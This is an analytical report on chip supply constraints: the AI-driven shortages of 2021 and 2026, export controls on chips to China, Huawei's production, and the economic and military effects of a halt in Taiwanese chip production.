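When the pandemic began, carmakers and electronics companies expected a slump and cancelled chip orders, and chipmakers gave the capacity to other customers. The economy then rebounded, but the carmakers could not get that capacity back. CNAS describes cars worth tens of thousands of dollars sitting unfinished because they lacked chips that cost a few dollars.

In September 2021, the consulting firm AlixPartners forecast that the chip shortage would cost carmakers $210 billion in revenue that year. CNAS gives this figure as the cost to carmakers, but their lost profit was probably far smaller, because they did not have to pay for parts for the cars they never built and could charge more for the cars they did build.

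The shortage had other causes besides cancelled orders. People working from home bought more PCs, and in early 2021 a winter storm in Texas and a fire at a Renesas plant in Japan stopped production of car chips. AI is not a plausible cause, because cars mostly use mature nodes, and even in 2024 the four main AI chip designers used only 7 percent of leading-edge wafers. A severe shortage can therefore happen without AI or large military orders when factories are nearly full and nobody can add capacity quickly.

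The shortage also made demand look larger than it was. Suppose buyers of some chip need 100 wafers a month and factories can make 90. Worried buyers place the same order with two suppliers, so orders total 200. The suppliers expand capacity to 130, which looks cautious next to those orders. Once deliveries catch up, buyers cancel the duplicates and use up their stockpiles, so orders fall to perhaps 80, leaving 50 wafers a month of capacity idle. According to CNAS, chipmakers made much the same mistake after 2021 and took significant losses.

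### Why new supply takes so long

TSMC and the big memory makers invested less in 2023 and 2024 than in 2022, even though the release of ChatGPT in late 2022 had set off a surge of spending on AI chips. CNAS attributes much of this caution to the recent overbuilding.

A chipmaker can sensibly hold back even if it believes that demand is probably real. Say a new factory would earn $10 billion if AI demand lasts and lose $15 billion if it collapses, and the company puts the chance that it lasts at 60 percent:

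*expected gain = 0.6 × $10 billion − 0.4 × $15 billion = 0*

TSMC has no reason to build more capacity, even though it thinks a shortage is more likely than a glut. Its chief executive, C.C. Wei, told investors in January 2026 that he was "very nervous" about whether AI demand was real.

Other explanations fit the same spending figures. Memory makers were losing money on memory and had less to invest, and the few suppliers all benefit from higher prices if none of them overbuilds. TSMC also had no obvious need for more capacity in early 2025, when its 3 nm lines were running at only about 70 percent, though they were full by the end of the year.

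Once a company decides to build, a new factory takes two to four years or longer. Even after the cleanroom is ready, engineers have to install the machines and adjust the process until enough chips work. The machines can also arrive late. In June 2026, Wei said TSMC was short of equipment for advanced chips because the equipment makers lacked components (Wang, 2026, *TSMC says AI demand affecting supply*).

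A factory approved in early 2023 would have opened between 2025 and 2027. The cuts of 2023 and 2024 therefore reduced supply just as AI demand took off. Factories approved in 2026 will mostly open between 2028 and 2030. The head of SK Hynix has said the memory shortage could last until 2030, which fits that timing, although he benefits if customers believe it.

CNAS points out that companies that expect to run out of electricity will order fewer chips, which gives chipmakers less reason to expand. Power was the usual constraint in 2024 and 2025, so it may have hidden some of the chip demand that appeared in 2026.

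### The shortage of 2026

CNAS collected several signs of the shortage that followed, including rental prices from the data company Silicon Data and industry forecasts for PCs and phones.

| | Earlier | Later |
|---|---|---|
| Use of TSMC's 3 nm capacity | about 70%, early 2025 | near or above 100%, since late 2025 |
| Some DRAM prices | 100, start of 2025 | over 700, end of 2025 |
| Flash storage prices | 100, start of 2025 | over 400, end of 2025 |
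| Rent for an Nvidia B200, per hour | $4.40, January 2026 | $5.04, March 2026 |
| World PC market | 100, 2025 | 89, 2026 |
| World smartphone market | 100, 2025 | 87, 2026 |

TSMC raised utilization above 100 percent by running machines beyond their planned capacity and postponing maintenance. It reportedly still turned down Nvidia's and Broadcom's requests for more wafers.

Some of the apparent demand may again consist of duplicate orders. In November 2025 Wei said demand for advanced chips was roughly three times what TSMC could make, far more than the 30 to 50 percent excess that analysts assumed in July 2026. Customers have booked TSMC's 2 nm capacity through 2028 and booked all the capacity of a planned Arizona factory before construction began. GPU rents are better evidence of demand than reservations, because a customer pays for every hour it rents, whether or not it uses the GPU.

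Memory prices rose severalfold while phone and PC sales fell, which suggests that device makers were getting less memory than they wanted. If sales had fallen simply because people wanted fewer phones and PCs, memory prices should have fallen too.

AI is the main cause of the memory shortage. According to CNAS, it now accounts for most DRAM demand, counting both HBM and the ordinary memory in AI servers. But the investment cuts and slower technical progress made the shortage worse. Memory makers used to raise output by fitting more bits on each wafer, and those gains have stalled over the past decade. With more factories or denser memory, the same AI demand would have displaced fewer phones. The evidence for displacement is weaker in logic chips, because phone makers are also leaving 3 nm to get 2 nm chips.

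A sevenfold price rise does not mean that AI took six-sevenths of the memory. Device makers can't easily do without memory, so a small shortfall can raise the price a great deal:

*price multiple = (share of the wanted quantity still available)^(−1/e)*

Here *e* is the price elasticity, the percentage by which purchases fall when the price rises by 1 percent. If *e* is 0.1, losing 18 percent of the supply multiplies the price by 0.82⁻¹⁰, or about seven. The value 0.1 is invented, but the example shows how AI could greatly raise prices while leaving other buyers with most of their chips.

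### Who went without

Some large buyers also could not get what they wanted. Analysts cut their forecast of Google's 2026 TPU production from four million to three million, reportedly because of a lack of CoWoS capacity. Meta decided to keep some older data centres in use for longer because it could not get new servers fast enough. Wang reports that Wei expected PC makers to cope by using less memory and offering weaker specifications.

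These companies could adapt in ways that a university cannot. CNAS warns that high prices could shut researchers out. It notes that Congress gave the National AI Research Resource, which provides computing power to American scientists, $30 million for fiscal 2026. The largest cloud companies are investing about 23,000 times that amount. The programme's full $30 million would have rented about 780 B200s for a year at January's price, but only 680 at March's.

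Some buyers can turn to other suppliers. *TSMC's AI bottleneck spills demand across the semiconductor supply chain* (Chen, 2026) describes orders moving to other foundries, packaging firms and overseas factories. This helps companies that can move their chip production, but it also brings AI companies into markets where smaller buyers used to face less competition.

The evidence on defence suppliers is mostly indirect. Few weapons use 3 nm chips, HBM or CoWoS, so AI companies do not compete directly for most weapons components. But weapons and radios do need ordinary memory and power-management chips, and AI data centres have made both scarce. A missile maker can afford to pay seven times as much for a memory chip because the chip is a tiny part of the missile's cost. It has more trouble getting the chip delivered at all, because a supplier with limited output has little reason to put a small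 customer first. The US government can legally require suppliers to put defence orders first, which gives the Pentagon some protection that a small civilian company lacks.

The clearest military harm from chip shortages so far has been to US intelligence agencies' access to up-to-date models, although a lack of suitable buildings also limited that access.

### Export controls on memory and chips

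Export controls restrict certain buyers and leave the factories running, so they show who benefits when a large customer leaves the market.

In December 2024 the US government restricted sales of high-bandwidth memory (HBM) to China. CSIS's *Understanding the Biden Administration’s Updated Export Controls* lists this first among eight major actions in that month's export control package. The official reason was largely military. *Commerce Strengthens Export Controls to Restrict China’s Capability to Produce Advanced Semiconductors* (2024), from the Bureau of Industry and Security, the Commerce Department agency that runs export controls, mentions chips for "the next generation of advanced weapon systems" as well as AI.

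The rules took effect on 2 December, but companies had until 31 December to comply with most provisions, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *NEW BIS LICENSE TYPE C71* (2024). Samsung's rush of sales to China came that month. Epoch AI estimates that Chinese firms had stockpiled more than 10 million foreign HBM stacks by the time the controls applied, enough for one to two million of Huawei's Ascend AI chips. It expects the stockpile to run out in 2026. The rule therefore took about two years to fully affect Chinese production.

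The American designers who bought the freed HBM were increasing their orders rapidly anyway, so they would have taken a larger share even without the rule. The rule probably let them buy that memory sooner and more cheaply.

The US relaxed its policy on finished chips in January 2026. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) ended the presumption that the bureau would refuse licences to sell chips such as Nvidia's H200 to China. Sellers must certify that the exports will not delay any American order or divert foundry capacity from American users. Shipments of a product to China also may not exceed half of its shipments to US customers.

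CNAS doubts that anyone can credibly make the first promise, because all AI chips compete for the same manufacturing capacity. The Council on Foreign Relations concluded that getting three million H200s in 2026 would give China more computing power than it could produce itself until 2028 or 2029 at the earliest. At 141 gigabytes each, those chips would also contain almost 10 percent of the HBM that SemiAnalysis expects the world to need in 2026. But to export that many under the 50 percent cap, Nvidia would first have to ship six million H200s to American customers. It probably has not, since it sold about 4.5 million AI chips of all kinds in 2025.

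In March 2026, uncertainty over the rules delayed H200 sales to China, and Nvidia moved TSMC capacity from the H200 to its new Vera Rubin chips, for which OpenAI, Google and other American companies had already placed firm orders. CNAS treats this as direct evidence that making chips for China reduces the supply for American buyers.

The evidence is good for packaging but weaker for logic. The H200 is a 5 nm-class chip and Rubin uses 3 nm, so TSMC can't make one on wafers meant for the other. It can convert some of the equipment, but that takes time. Nvidia also had a large stock of unsold H200s, which was a reason to make fewer of them regardless of US policy.

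The latest rules deal with Chinese companies that rent American chips abroad. In May 2026 the Bureau of Industry and Security (2026) reminded exporters that they still needed licences to sell advanced chips to Chinese-owned firms outside China. Renting them remained easier than buying them. In November, ABC News' *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access to American AI* (2026) reports, the government ordered overseas data centres that serve companies from China, Russia, Iran and some other countries to identify their end users. Chip sales to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil also need additional licences. Johnson's *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (2026) describes data centres run by third parties as the main target. ABC News reports that the rule applied immediately, on 16 November, while EconoTimes' *U.S. Tightens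 AI Chip Access Rules as Lawmakers Probe Megaspeed Case* (2026) gives 19 November.

Rented computing may matter to China as much as Huawei does. The Russian site ServerNews (2026), citing the South China Morning Post, reports a forecast that remote access will give China the equivalent of about 1 million H100s in 2026 and 2.8 million by the end of 2027. The new rule is too recent to have shown any effect, but if it works, other customers will rent the GPUs in Malaysia instead.

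These effects concern commercial AI, although the export controls were justified on military grounds. A military that buys a few chips at a time can probably still get them through smugglers or resellers, even if the controls greatly reduce China's total computing power.

### Huawei as a test of the leading edge

Export controls have kept Huawei from using TSMC's newest processes, so its chips offer a test of whether AI needs those processes. Epoch AI's *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?* (Somala and Bye, 2026) estimates that Huawei will produce about one twenty-fifth as much computing power as Nvidia this year.

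| 2026 | Huawei | Nvidia |
|---|---|---|
| AI chips produced | 1.5 million | 5.9 million |
| Their computing power, in H100-equivalents | 0.88 million | 23 million |
| Transistors per square millimetre, newest process | 113 million | 224 million |
| Peak 4-bit operations per second | 2 quadrillion (Ascend 950) | 13.5 quadrillion (B300) |
| Memory bandwidth | 4 TB/s (Ascend 950DT) | 8 TB/s (B300) |

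SMIC, China's leading foundry, makes the Ascend 950 on a 7 nm-class process called N+3, without EUV machines. Huawei shrank the logic dies from about 665 square millimetres in its previous chip to about 400, probably because large dies have poor yields on this process. The smaller dies add to the disadvantage of lower transistor density.

Huawei's production is currently limited by HBM, which is much scarcer than logic dies. SemiAnalysis estimated that SMIC could make 60,000 advanced wafers a month in 2026, and that a third of that would be enough for millions of Ascend dies. Huawei has therefore divided the Ascend 950 into two versions. The 950PR handles prefill and uses slower memory that Chinese factories can supply. The 950DT uses HBM for decode, when memory speed matters most.

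Epoch AI also estimates what Huawei could produce with only Chinese HBM. It splits the gap with Nvidia into two factors:

*gap in computing power = gap in usable HBM × gap in computing power per gigabyte*

*2026: 73 × 2.7 ≈ 200*

*2028: 11 × 9 ≈ 100*

On a logarithmic scale, the second factor explains 19 percent of the gap in 2026 and 48 percent in 2028. It reflects chip design and packaging as well as the process node, so the node alone explains at most these shares. Memory is the larger problem for Huawei now, but a lack of leading-edge logic will hurt it more as Chinese HBM production grows. Epoch AI estimates that even if Huawei smuggled in ten times its domestic HBM supply in 2028, it would reach only 11 percent of Nvidia's output.

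The Council on Foreign Relations argues that even a hundredfold increase in Huawei's production by 2027 would leave it below half of Nvidia's. This is roughly consistent with Epoch AI's estimate for domestic memory alone, which is half a percent of Nvidia's output. It doesn't fit the full 2026 estimate of just under 4 percent, because a hundredfold increase from that level would be almost four times Nvidia's present output.

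#### What Huawei's chips can do

The best evidence in Huawei's favour comes from DeepSeek, a leading Chinese AI developer. In December 2026 it released the software it uses to run its V4.1 Flash model on Huawei's Ascend 950, and said the chips already handled substantial user traffic. TechNode's *DeepSeek opens production inference code for Huawei Ascend chips* (2026) reports that over a two-hour period, requests averaged about 98,000 input tokens, the median wait for the first token was 277 milliseconds, and each answer then arrived at about 138 tokens a second.

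Those are good speeds for any chip, but caching helped a lot. *DeepSeek再开源 国产算力再提速* (2026), in the Chinese state newspaper 科技日报, reports that the system had already processed and stored 97.2 percent of the input, so the chips had to process only about 2,800 new tokens per request. DeepSeek also chose the two hours itself, and the speeds do not show how many chips or how much electricity it needed.

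Chinese chips have done less well in training than in inference. DeepSeek tried to train its R2 model on Huawei's Ascend chips but could not complete a run, even with help from Huawei's engineers, and went back to Nvidia. Epoch AI blames Huawei's immature software, so this failure is poor evidence about the manufacturing process. Success in inference can still help with training. Zhong Xinlong, an expert interviewed by 科技日报, expects Chinese developers to move inference to domestic chips and free their best foreign ones for developing new models.

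#### Scale and energy at Horinger

Cottier and Bye (2026), in *What Huawei’s Horinger data center reveals about China’s compute gap*, estimate that Huawei's data centre at Horinger in Inner Mongolia has the computing power of 81,000 H100s, with a 90 percent interval of 36,000 to 141,000. That is about 7 percent of the computing power of SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee, the world's largest AI data centre, with a range of roughly 3 to 12 percent. They used satellite images to estimate the site's electrical power from the size and number of its cooling units, then worked out which chips Huawei could have installed. Only two other Chinese sites they examined are likely to match or slightly exceed Horinger.

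According to Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* (2026), the site's computing equipment draws up to 170 megawatts, or 2.1 kilowatts per H100-equivalent. OpenAI's figure at the end of 2025 was about 1.1 kilowatts. Tom's Hardware's *Huawei's new AI CloudMatrix cluster beats Nvidia's GB200 by brute force* reports that one Huawei system used about four times the power of one Nvidia system. The Huawei system was also faster, so the gap in energy used per operation was smaller.

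China can afford this inefficiency. Electricity cost $56 per megawatt-hour in some Chinese regions in 2025, according to Tom's Hardware. At that price, powering one H100-equivalent at Horinger costs about $1,000 a year before cooling, compared with $79,000 to build and equip its share of the site.

Horinger is an imperfect test of Chinese chip manufacturing, however, because nearly all its chips are Ascend 910Cs, which SemiAnalysis says are not made in China. A teardown found logic dies from TSMC and high-bandwidth memory from South Korea. The Ascend 950 is a better test, but only production from the last year counts, and export controls have also restricted Huawei's access to memory and chipmaking machines.

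DeepSeek serves a current model on Huawei chips made with a 7 nm-class process. This contradicts, at least for inference, the claim that cutting-edge AI is virtually impossible without state-of-the-art chips. But no Chinese company has shown that it can match the scale of American AI computing with 7 nm-class chips.

### Earthquakes and gas supplies

Natural disasters can also stop chip factories. In April 2024, the strongest earthquake in 25 years struck eastern Taiwan. TSMC evacuated some of its factories and said more than 70 percent of its machines were running again within ten hours. None of its EUV machines was damaged. The company estimated its loss at about NT$3 billion, less than half a percent of its revenue that quarter. A weaker earthquake in January 2025 cost more, about NT$5.3 billion, because it struck closer to the advanced factories in Tainan.

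Within a few months, TSMC replaced most of the production it lost in the 2024 earthquake. A factory can replace ruined wafers later only if it has spare capacity, and in 2026 the 3 nm lines had none. The same earthquake would therefore probably do more harm to the supply of AI chips today, even if it damaged no more machines than it did then.

The 2026 war with Iran threatened the supply of helium and natural gas from Qatar. Chipmakers use helium to cool wafers during production and have no easy substitute for it. Qatar produces roughly a third of the world's helium, as a by-product of natural gas, and ships it through the Strait of Hormuz, which borders Iran. Taiwan generates more than 40 percent of its electricity from gas, much of it from Qatar. South Korea, where Samsung and SK Hynix make most of the world's HBM, also buys Qatari helium and gas.

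Any fall in TSMC's output because of the war was too small to stand out in its accounts. Revenue kept rising through the third quarter of 2026, and TSMC was adding 3 nm capacity throughout. In June, Wei listed the industry's constraints as chips, memory, packaging, testing, cooling and power supply, but not helium. Rising prices can hide a small fall in output, and chipmakers can run on stored and recycled helium for a while. The war is therefore decent evidence that chip factories can get through some months of disruption, but not that they could withstand a longer one.

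## Studies of a halt in Taiwanese chip production

No recent earthquake or energy shortage has stopped Taiwan's chip factories for long, so the evidence on a halt of several months comes from economic models and war games. Most cover the whole economy or a naval campaign, with only brief mention of AI chips.

### Economic models of a blockade or war

The most detailed recent estimate comes from Bloomberg Economics (2026), which modelled five ways that relations across the Taiwan Strait could develop over five years but did not model an earthquake. The costliest is a war between the United States and China, at about $10.6 trillion in the first year.

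| | Blockade | US-China war |
|---|---|---|
| Assumed length | one year | one year |
| Output of phones and other advanced electronics | −60% | −75% outside China |
| Output of cars and other users of older chips | −30% | −65% outside China |
| US GDP | −3.2% | −6.6% |
| China's GDP | −8.9% | −11% |
| Taiwan's GDP | −12.5% | −40% (assumed) |
| World GDP | −5.3% | −9.6% |

Bloomberg Economics starts from Taiwan's share of the world's factory capacity, 62 percent for the most advanced logic chips and 31 percent for less advanced ones. It assumes a blockade would remove all of that supply. In a war, China would also stop exporting its own chips, removing another 32 percent of less advanced capacity, and sanctions and shipping problems would disrupt factories elsewhere. Bloomberg Economics then cuts the output of every chip-using industry roughly in line with its loss of chips, and adds the effects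 of lost trade and a fall in financial markets.

The proportional cut greatly affects the result. *Supply Chain Disruptions, the Structure of Production Networks* (2025) explains that in a standard equilibrium model, losing a supplier only makes the chip more expensive. If a $30,000 car contains $500 of chips and their price doubles, the car costs 1.7 percent more. But without the chips, nobody can finish the car, so equilibrium models can overlook most of the short-run damage. Bloomberg Economics avoids this mistake but may overstate the damage, since manufacturers would save scarce chips for their most valuable products. In its worse case, all production that depends on chips stops and a war costs more than 15 percent of world GDP.

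Bloomberg Economics chose a full year for simplicity, but that is probably too long for either a war or a blockade. It finds a few months plausible for a war and expects a blockade to end much sooner than a year. However, factories left idle by a blockade could need months to restart.

Other estimates differ a good deal. Rhodium Group, a research firm, put the cost of a blockade at $2 trillion, according to Fortune (2023), about a third of what Bloomberg's 5.3 percent estimate implies. Mickle's *The looming Taiwan chip disaster that Silicon Valley has long ignored* describes a confidential report that the consulting firm McKinsey wrote for the US chip industry in 2022. McKinsey estimated that losing Taiwan's chips would cut output by 11 percent in the United States and 16 percent in China, larger declines than in Bloomberg's war scenario. It also found that many large US technology companies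 could operate for several months on the chips they had, while Bloomberg Economics expects inventories to run out within weeks.

None of these estimates separates AI chips from other chips. Bloomberg Economics counts AI accelerators within computers and electronics, but its 62 percent average is too low for accelerators because TSMC makes nearly all of them. It estimates that Apple, which relies on Taiwan for its most advanced chips, could lose more than 90 percent of iPhone sales, while PC makers would lose 30 to 40 percent of their revenue because Intel supplies most PC processors. Nvidia's position is much closer to Apple's. Bloomberg Economics says a slump in AI investment could make the losses larger than its model shows, but it does not estimate how much computing power AI developers would lose.

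### War games

CSIS studied a blockade of Taiwan in 26 war games, and its *Report Launch* (2025) explains how they worked. Each game simulated up to 20 weeks, starting in 2028. For each week, the researchers calculated how many merchant ships were available, how many got through, and how their cargo affected Taiwan's energy supply. The players saw the results before making their next decisions.

In the war game described in Military Times' *A Chinese blockade could cripple Taiwan's electricity, war game warns* (2025), energy was Taiwan's weakest point. If no ship gets through, coal runs out in week nine and electricity production falls to 20 percent of normal, enough only for emergency services. All manufacturing stops, including chip production. A blockade could therefore halt TSMC without damaging its factories. With larger fuel stocks and other preparations, Taiwan still has about 80 percent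 of its electricity in week eight.

The outcome also depends on whether the United States intervenes. In one war game, electricity fell to 35 percent of its normal level, and American and Taiwanese convoys fully restored it by week 20 but lost more than a hundred merchant ships. Bloomberg's estimate that a year-long blockade would cost Taiwan 12.5 percent of GDP makes sense only if a lot of fuel gets through, because an economy with a fifth of its electricity would shrink far more.

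*Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (2024) reviews Intelligence Rising, a role-playing exercise about AI in which teams represent governments and AI companies. In about a third of the most recent games, computing power was the main reason for China's actions toward Taiwan, and the Chinese military seized TSMC's factories. This set Western AI companies back significantly, and in some games China gained computing power by restarting the factories. The results depend on what the players and organisers believe about AI, so they are weak evidence of what China would do. They also don't include an estimate of how many chips the companies would lose.

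### Installed chips keep running

A simple calculation can fill part of this gap. A halt in production does not switch off the accelerators already in data centres. It stops growth first, so the damage depends on how fast AI developers planned to grow:

*share of planned computing power after t years = (1 − f)ᵗ ÷ gᵗ*

Here *g* is the planned growth factor per year and *f* is the share of chips that fail each year. The world's stock of AI computing power roughly tripled in 2025. If it were due to triple again but no chips arrived for twelve months, developers would end the year with one-third of the planned total, even if every chip still worked. The 10 percent failure rate in the next table is an assumption, and probably a high one.

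| Planned growth per year | 12 months, no failures | 12 months, 10% fail | 24 months, no failures | 24 months, 10% fail a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5× | 67% | 60% | 44% | 36% |
| 2× | 50% | 45% | 25% | 20% |
| 3× | 33% | 30% | 11% | 9% |
| 4× | 25% | 23% | 6% | 5% |

Planned growth accounts for much more of the shortfall than chip failures do. If a buyer had planned to triple its capacity each year, a 10 percent failure rate would lower the share of planned capacity it has after one year without deliveries by only three percentage points, while a second year without deliveries would lower it by 22. A buyer that had planned no growth would lose only the failed chips.

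The table also assumes that deliveries stop at once, which they would not. Chips take about eight weeks to go from packaging to sale and about three more months to install, so computing power in operation could keep growing for about five months after TSMC stopped. If developers had planned to triple their computing power in a year, they would end that year with 53 percent of the planned total instead of 33 percent, provided the finished chips had already left Taiwan.

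### Frontier laboratories and armed forces

Frontier developers are very vulnerable to a halt because most of their chips are new. By Epoch AI's median estimates, if the five leading developers had received no new chips in 2025, they would have ended the year with a quarter of the computing power they actually had.

They could also outbid other users for existing chips. But they already used 38 percent of the chips in operation at the end of 2025, so even taking all the rest would have multiplied their computing power by only 2.6. That equals about eight months of growth at their 2025 rate.

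An armed force with modest needs, by contrast, could rent chips from a commercial cloud company, leaving fewer for other customers. The ministry in the earlier example would need 100,000 H100-equivalents, only 0.6 percent of the operating stock. A government that urgently needed the chips could pay more than most companies or use its legal powers to get them.

A long war would be harder to supply because chips wear out. If 10 percent failed each year and no new ones came, 59 percent would be left after five years. The same 100,000 would then make up about 1 percent of the stock, so the ministry would still have plenty. If its needs grew tenfold, it would require more than 10 percent, and other users would notice. The commercial stock is also less useful if an enemy can attack the data centres or if the work must be done in a classified building.

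A halt would threaten the supply of weapons more than military data centres, because armies use up the chips in missiles and drones and can't replace them with accelerators from a cloud data centre. In Bloomberg's war scenario, the world loses 63 percent of its capacity to make less advanced chips, which account for most of the Pentagon's chip spending. A long war would therefore probably hurt weapons production well before it left the US military short of AI computing, although the Pentagon could claim a large share of the less advanced chips that American factories still made.

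### What US priority orders can reach

The United States could make such claims under the Defense Production Act of 1950. Title I lets the president require companies to accept government contracts for materials and services and prioritize those contracts over other work, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The DPA Modernization Act of 2026* (2026).

Companies call these contracts rated orders. *Summary of DPAS Requirements* (2025), from the American foundry SkyWater Technology, describes two ratings, with DX orders taking priority over DO orders and both taking priority over unrated orders. If two orders have the same rating, the company fills the earlier one first. The regulations require a company to accept a rated order for anything it normally supplies, even if it has already promised its output to others (Bureau of Export Administration (2000)). Supplier terms from GE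 Aerospace (2012) give a company 15 working days to accept or reject a DO order and 10 for a DX order, and it must explain any rejection in writing.

Suppose a chip designer receives 1,000 accelerators a week and has promised all of them to cloud companies. If the Pentagon places a DO order for 50 a week, it gets its 50 and the cloud companies share the other 950. If deliveries then stop while the designer has 3,000 accelerators in its American warehouse, the Pentagon could get 50 a week for 60 weeks if it kept ordering. The cloud companies would get the rest only if the government did not need them. Priority orders therefore protect a small customer well without increasing the supply of chips.

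In the United States, these orders can cover American chip designers' inventories, factories and probably cloud companies' computing services. They do not bind factories in Taiwan, because those are under Taiwanese law. GE Aerospace's terms state that the system does not apply to international suppliers. An American designer could give the Pentagon a larger share of the chips it gets from TSMC, but the Act would not legally require TSMC to make more chips or make them sooner. For that, the United States would need TSMC's agreement or the Taiwanese government's help, and neither could get chips through a blockade.

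The powers have come close to lapsing, as most of the Act was due to expire on 30 September 2026. The Senate Appropriations Committee's (2026) draft of the stopgap spending law included an extension, and the final law funds the government through 11 December, according to the White House's *Congressional Bill H.R. 6500 Signed into Law* (2026). The extension probably ends on the same day. A bill in the House would renew the Act until 2031 but allow priority orders only during a declared national emergency, natural disaster or public health emergency. A war over Taiwan would easily justify such a declaration, but the president could no longer use the orders at his own discretion to prepare for such a war.

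### Factories outside Taiwan

New factories outside Taiwan would reduce the loss. In July 2026, TSMC raised its planned investment in Arizona by $100 billion, to $265 billion. The extra money is for advanced packaging and several factories at 2 nm and below. Wei said there would probably be four or more of these factories, but he would not give a firm schedule because the pace depends on the market. TSMC is also expanding in Taiwan, where it is building 13 leading-edge and packaging factories.

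| Site | Product | Timing or status |
|---|---|---|
| TSMC, Arizona, first factory | 4 nm | in production since 2025 |
| TSMC, Arizona | 3 nm | volume production in the third quarter of 2027 |
| TSMC, Japan | 3 nm | 2028 |
| TSMC, Arizona, later factories | 2 nm and below, packaging | no firm schedule |
| Samsung, Texas | chips for Tesla | first customer signed in July 2025 |
| Intel, Arizona and Ohio | its own and other companies' chips | still seeking large outside customers in early 2026 |

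Intel and Samsung have had more trouble finding customers than raising money. Mickle reports that their technology had fallen behind TSMC's, and that chips from American factories cost over 25 percent more. Without enough orders, the two companies could not meet the terms of their federal subsidies, and the government cut their grants by a combined $2.3 billion. It later took a 10 percent stake in Intel in return for $8.9 billion that it had already promised. Nvidia invested $5 billion in Intel, and Apple's engineers began to evaluate its factories. Even if these efforts succeed, Wei estimates that a customer needs about five years to choose a new technology, test it and reach volume production.

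The United States is on track to spend $200 billion on chip factories through 2030, which would raise its capacity by half. According to SEMI, the industry association that Mickle cites, it would still have only 10 percent of world chip production in 2030, about the same share as in 2020, because other countries are also building factories. Powers-Riggs and Bresnick (2025), in *Taiwan's Silicon Shield Is Turning Into a Target*, do not expect the United States to become meaningfully independent of Taiwan's chip industry before 2030.

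With a few new factories, the United States could protect a good part of its AI chip supply without replacing all of Taiwan's output, if it gave AI chips priority over phones. At 20 large GPUs per wafer, as in the earlier example, a plant making 25,000 leading-edge wafers a month could supply the logic for 6 million GPUs a year, about as many AI chips as Nvidia will produce in 2026. At SemiAnalysis's much lower count of 6.4 Rubin GPUs per wafer, it could supply 1.9 million. But packaging 6 million GPUs would also take about 490,000 CoWoS wafers, three-quarters of the world's supply in 2025.

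The Pentagon's Secure Enclave award to Intel is about 1 percent of TSMC's planned spending in Arizona. It could help with weapons and classified systems, which need few chips, but it would do little for frontier AI developers.

### Packaging, memory and lithography

Packaging is the most obvious gap in the American plans. In October 2025, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, visited Arizona to celebrate the company's first AI chip made in the United States, but the chip still had to go to Taiwan for packaging. Until TSMC opens packaging plants in Arizona or customers switch to Intel's EMIB, a blockade of Taiwan would leave Arizona's AI dies unfinished. Packaging should be easier to move than logic production, since TSMC nearly doubled its packaging capacity within a year, but the new plants also need customers, staff and machines.

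Moving both logic and packaging to Arizona would not secure the supply of HBM, most of which comes from South Korea, close to any war over Taiwan. Bloomberg Economics expects such a war to cut South Korea's GDP by 23 percent. The Columbian's *Xi, Biden and the $10 Trillion Cost of War Over Taiwan* describes an earlier Bloomberg model, which assumed that the world would also lose most of its access to South Korean chips. That model therefore put the loss of advanced electronics at 85 percent, compared with 75 percent in the 2026 version. Micron, the American memory maker, could not quickly replace SK Hynix and Samsung. A blockade of Taiwan alone would leave Korean memory production running, but there would be no accelerators to use much of the HBM.

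ASML's monopoly on EUV machines is a separate risk, because a halt in Taiwan would not stop the Dutch company from building them. If ASML itself stopped, factories could keep using their existing machines as long as they got spare parts and maintenance. As with installed AI chips, the loss would first stop growth. It would be most damaging after an attack on Taiwan, when chipmakers would need new machines to replace the lost factories. An analyst on TSMC's July call said ASML had just announced an expansion of EUV production for 2028, but this would not add a second supplier.

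### Whether dependence on Taiwan deters an attack

Taiwan's chip industry may protect the island, an idea known as the "silicon shield". A halt in production would also hurt China, which gives it a reason not to cause one. The economic models support this, because in both Bloomberg's and McKinsey's estimates China loses a larger share of its economy than the United States does. Mickle writes that the US commitment to Taiwan once rested on geopolitics and respect for democracy, but that the island is now critical to US economic survival. This dependence also gives Washington a stronger reason to defend Taiwan.

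But economic losses do not always deter governments. Chip executives told the White House in 2021 that Xi Jinping was unlikely to take Taiwan because doing so would damage China's economy. After Russia invaded Ukraine, Jake Sullivan, then national security adviser, told them that countries would seize territory even if it hurt their own economies.

Powers-Riggs and Bresnick argue that export controls have weakened Taiwan's "silicon shield", because China has less to lose from a halt in advanced chips that it can no longer buy freely. This is true of AI accelerators, and the shield is probably weaker than it was. But much of it remains, because most of the projected damage to China is to electronics, cars, machinery and trade, which the controls on AI chips hardly affect. China's AI industry also still uses Taiwanese silicon, including the TSMC dies in Huawei's older chips and the Nvidia chips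 that Chinese companies rent abroad.

New factories in Arizona could weaken the US incentive to defend Taiwan. Howard Lutnick, the US commerce secretary, wants to move 40 percent of Taiwan's chip manufacturing to the United States, and the more of it moves, the less the United States would lose by letting Taiwan fall. Taiwan's government seems aware of this, since it has an unofficial rule that TSMC must introduce its newest technology on the island first.

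### Whether AI makes Taiwan a greater prize

Powers-Riggs and Bresnick worry more that AI could turn the shield into a target. If Chinese leaders believed that the United States was about to gain a decisive advantage from AI, they could try to stop the supply of chips it depends on. Stratechery's *TSMC Risk* similarly argues that if only the United States had AI that gave it an unassailable military advantage, China's best strategy would be to take TSMC "off of the board", which it could do with missiles alone. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) adds that an invasion would hurt Western AI much more than Chinese AI and could give China a decisive advantage.

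Chinese leaders may also see a reason to attack soon, because an attack would do less harm to American AI once factories outside Taiwan could meet more of the demand for chips. But the opportunity would last until at least 2030, which gives them little reason to hurry, and TSMC's new factories in Taiwan may extend it.

There are also good reasons to doubt that AI would decide whether China moves against Taiwan. Powers-Riggs and Bresnick themselves consider Taiwan's status a fundamentally political issue for China, and they list China's fragile economy and its military's corruption and lack of combat experience as reasons for caution. Chinese leaders may also think American companies exaggerate how close they are to human-level AI. Bloomberg Economics names a move toward formal independence as the most likely trigger for an invasion. It considers war unlikely for now and expects tensions short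 of a major crisis.

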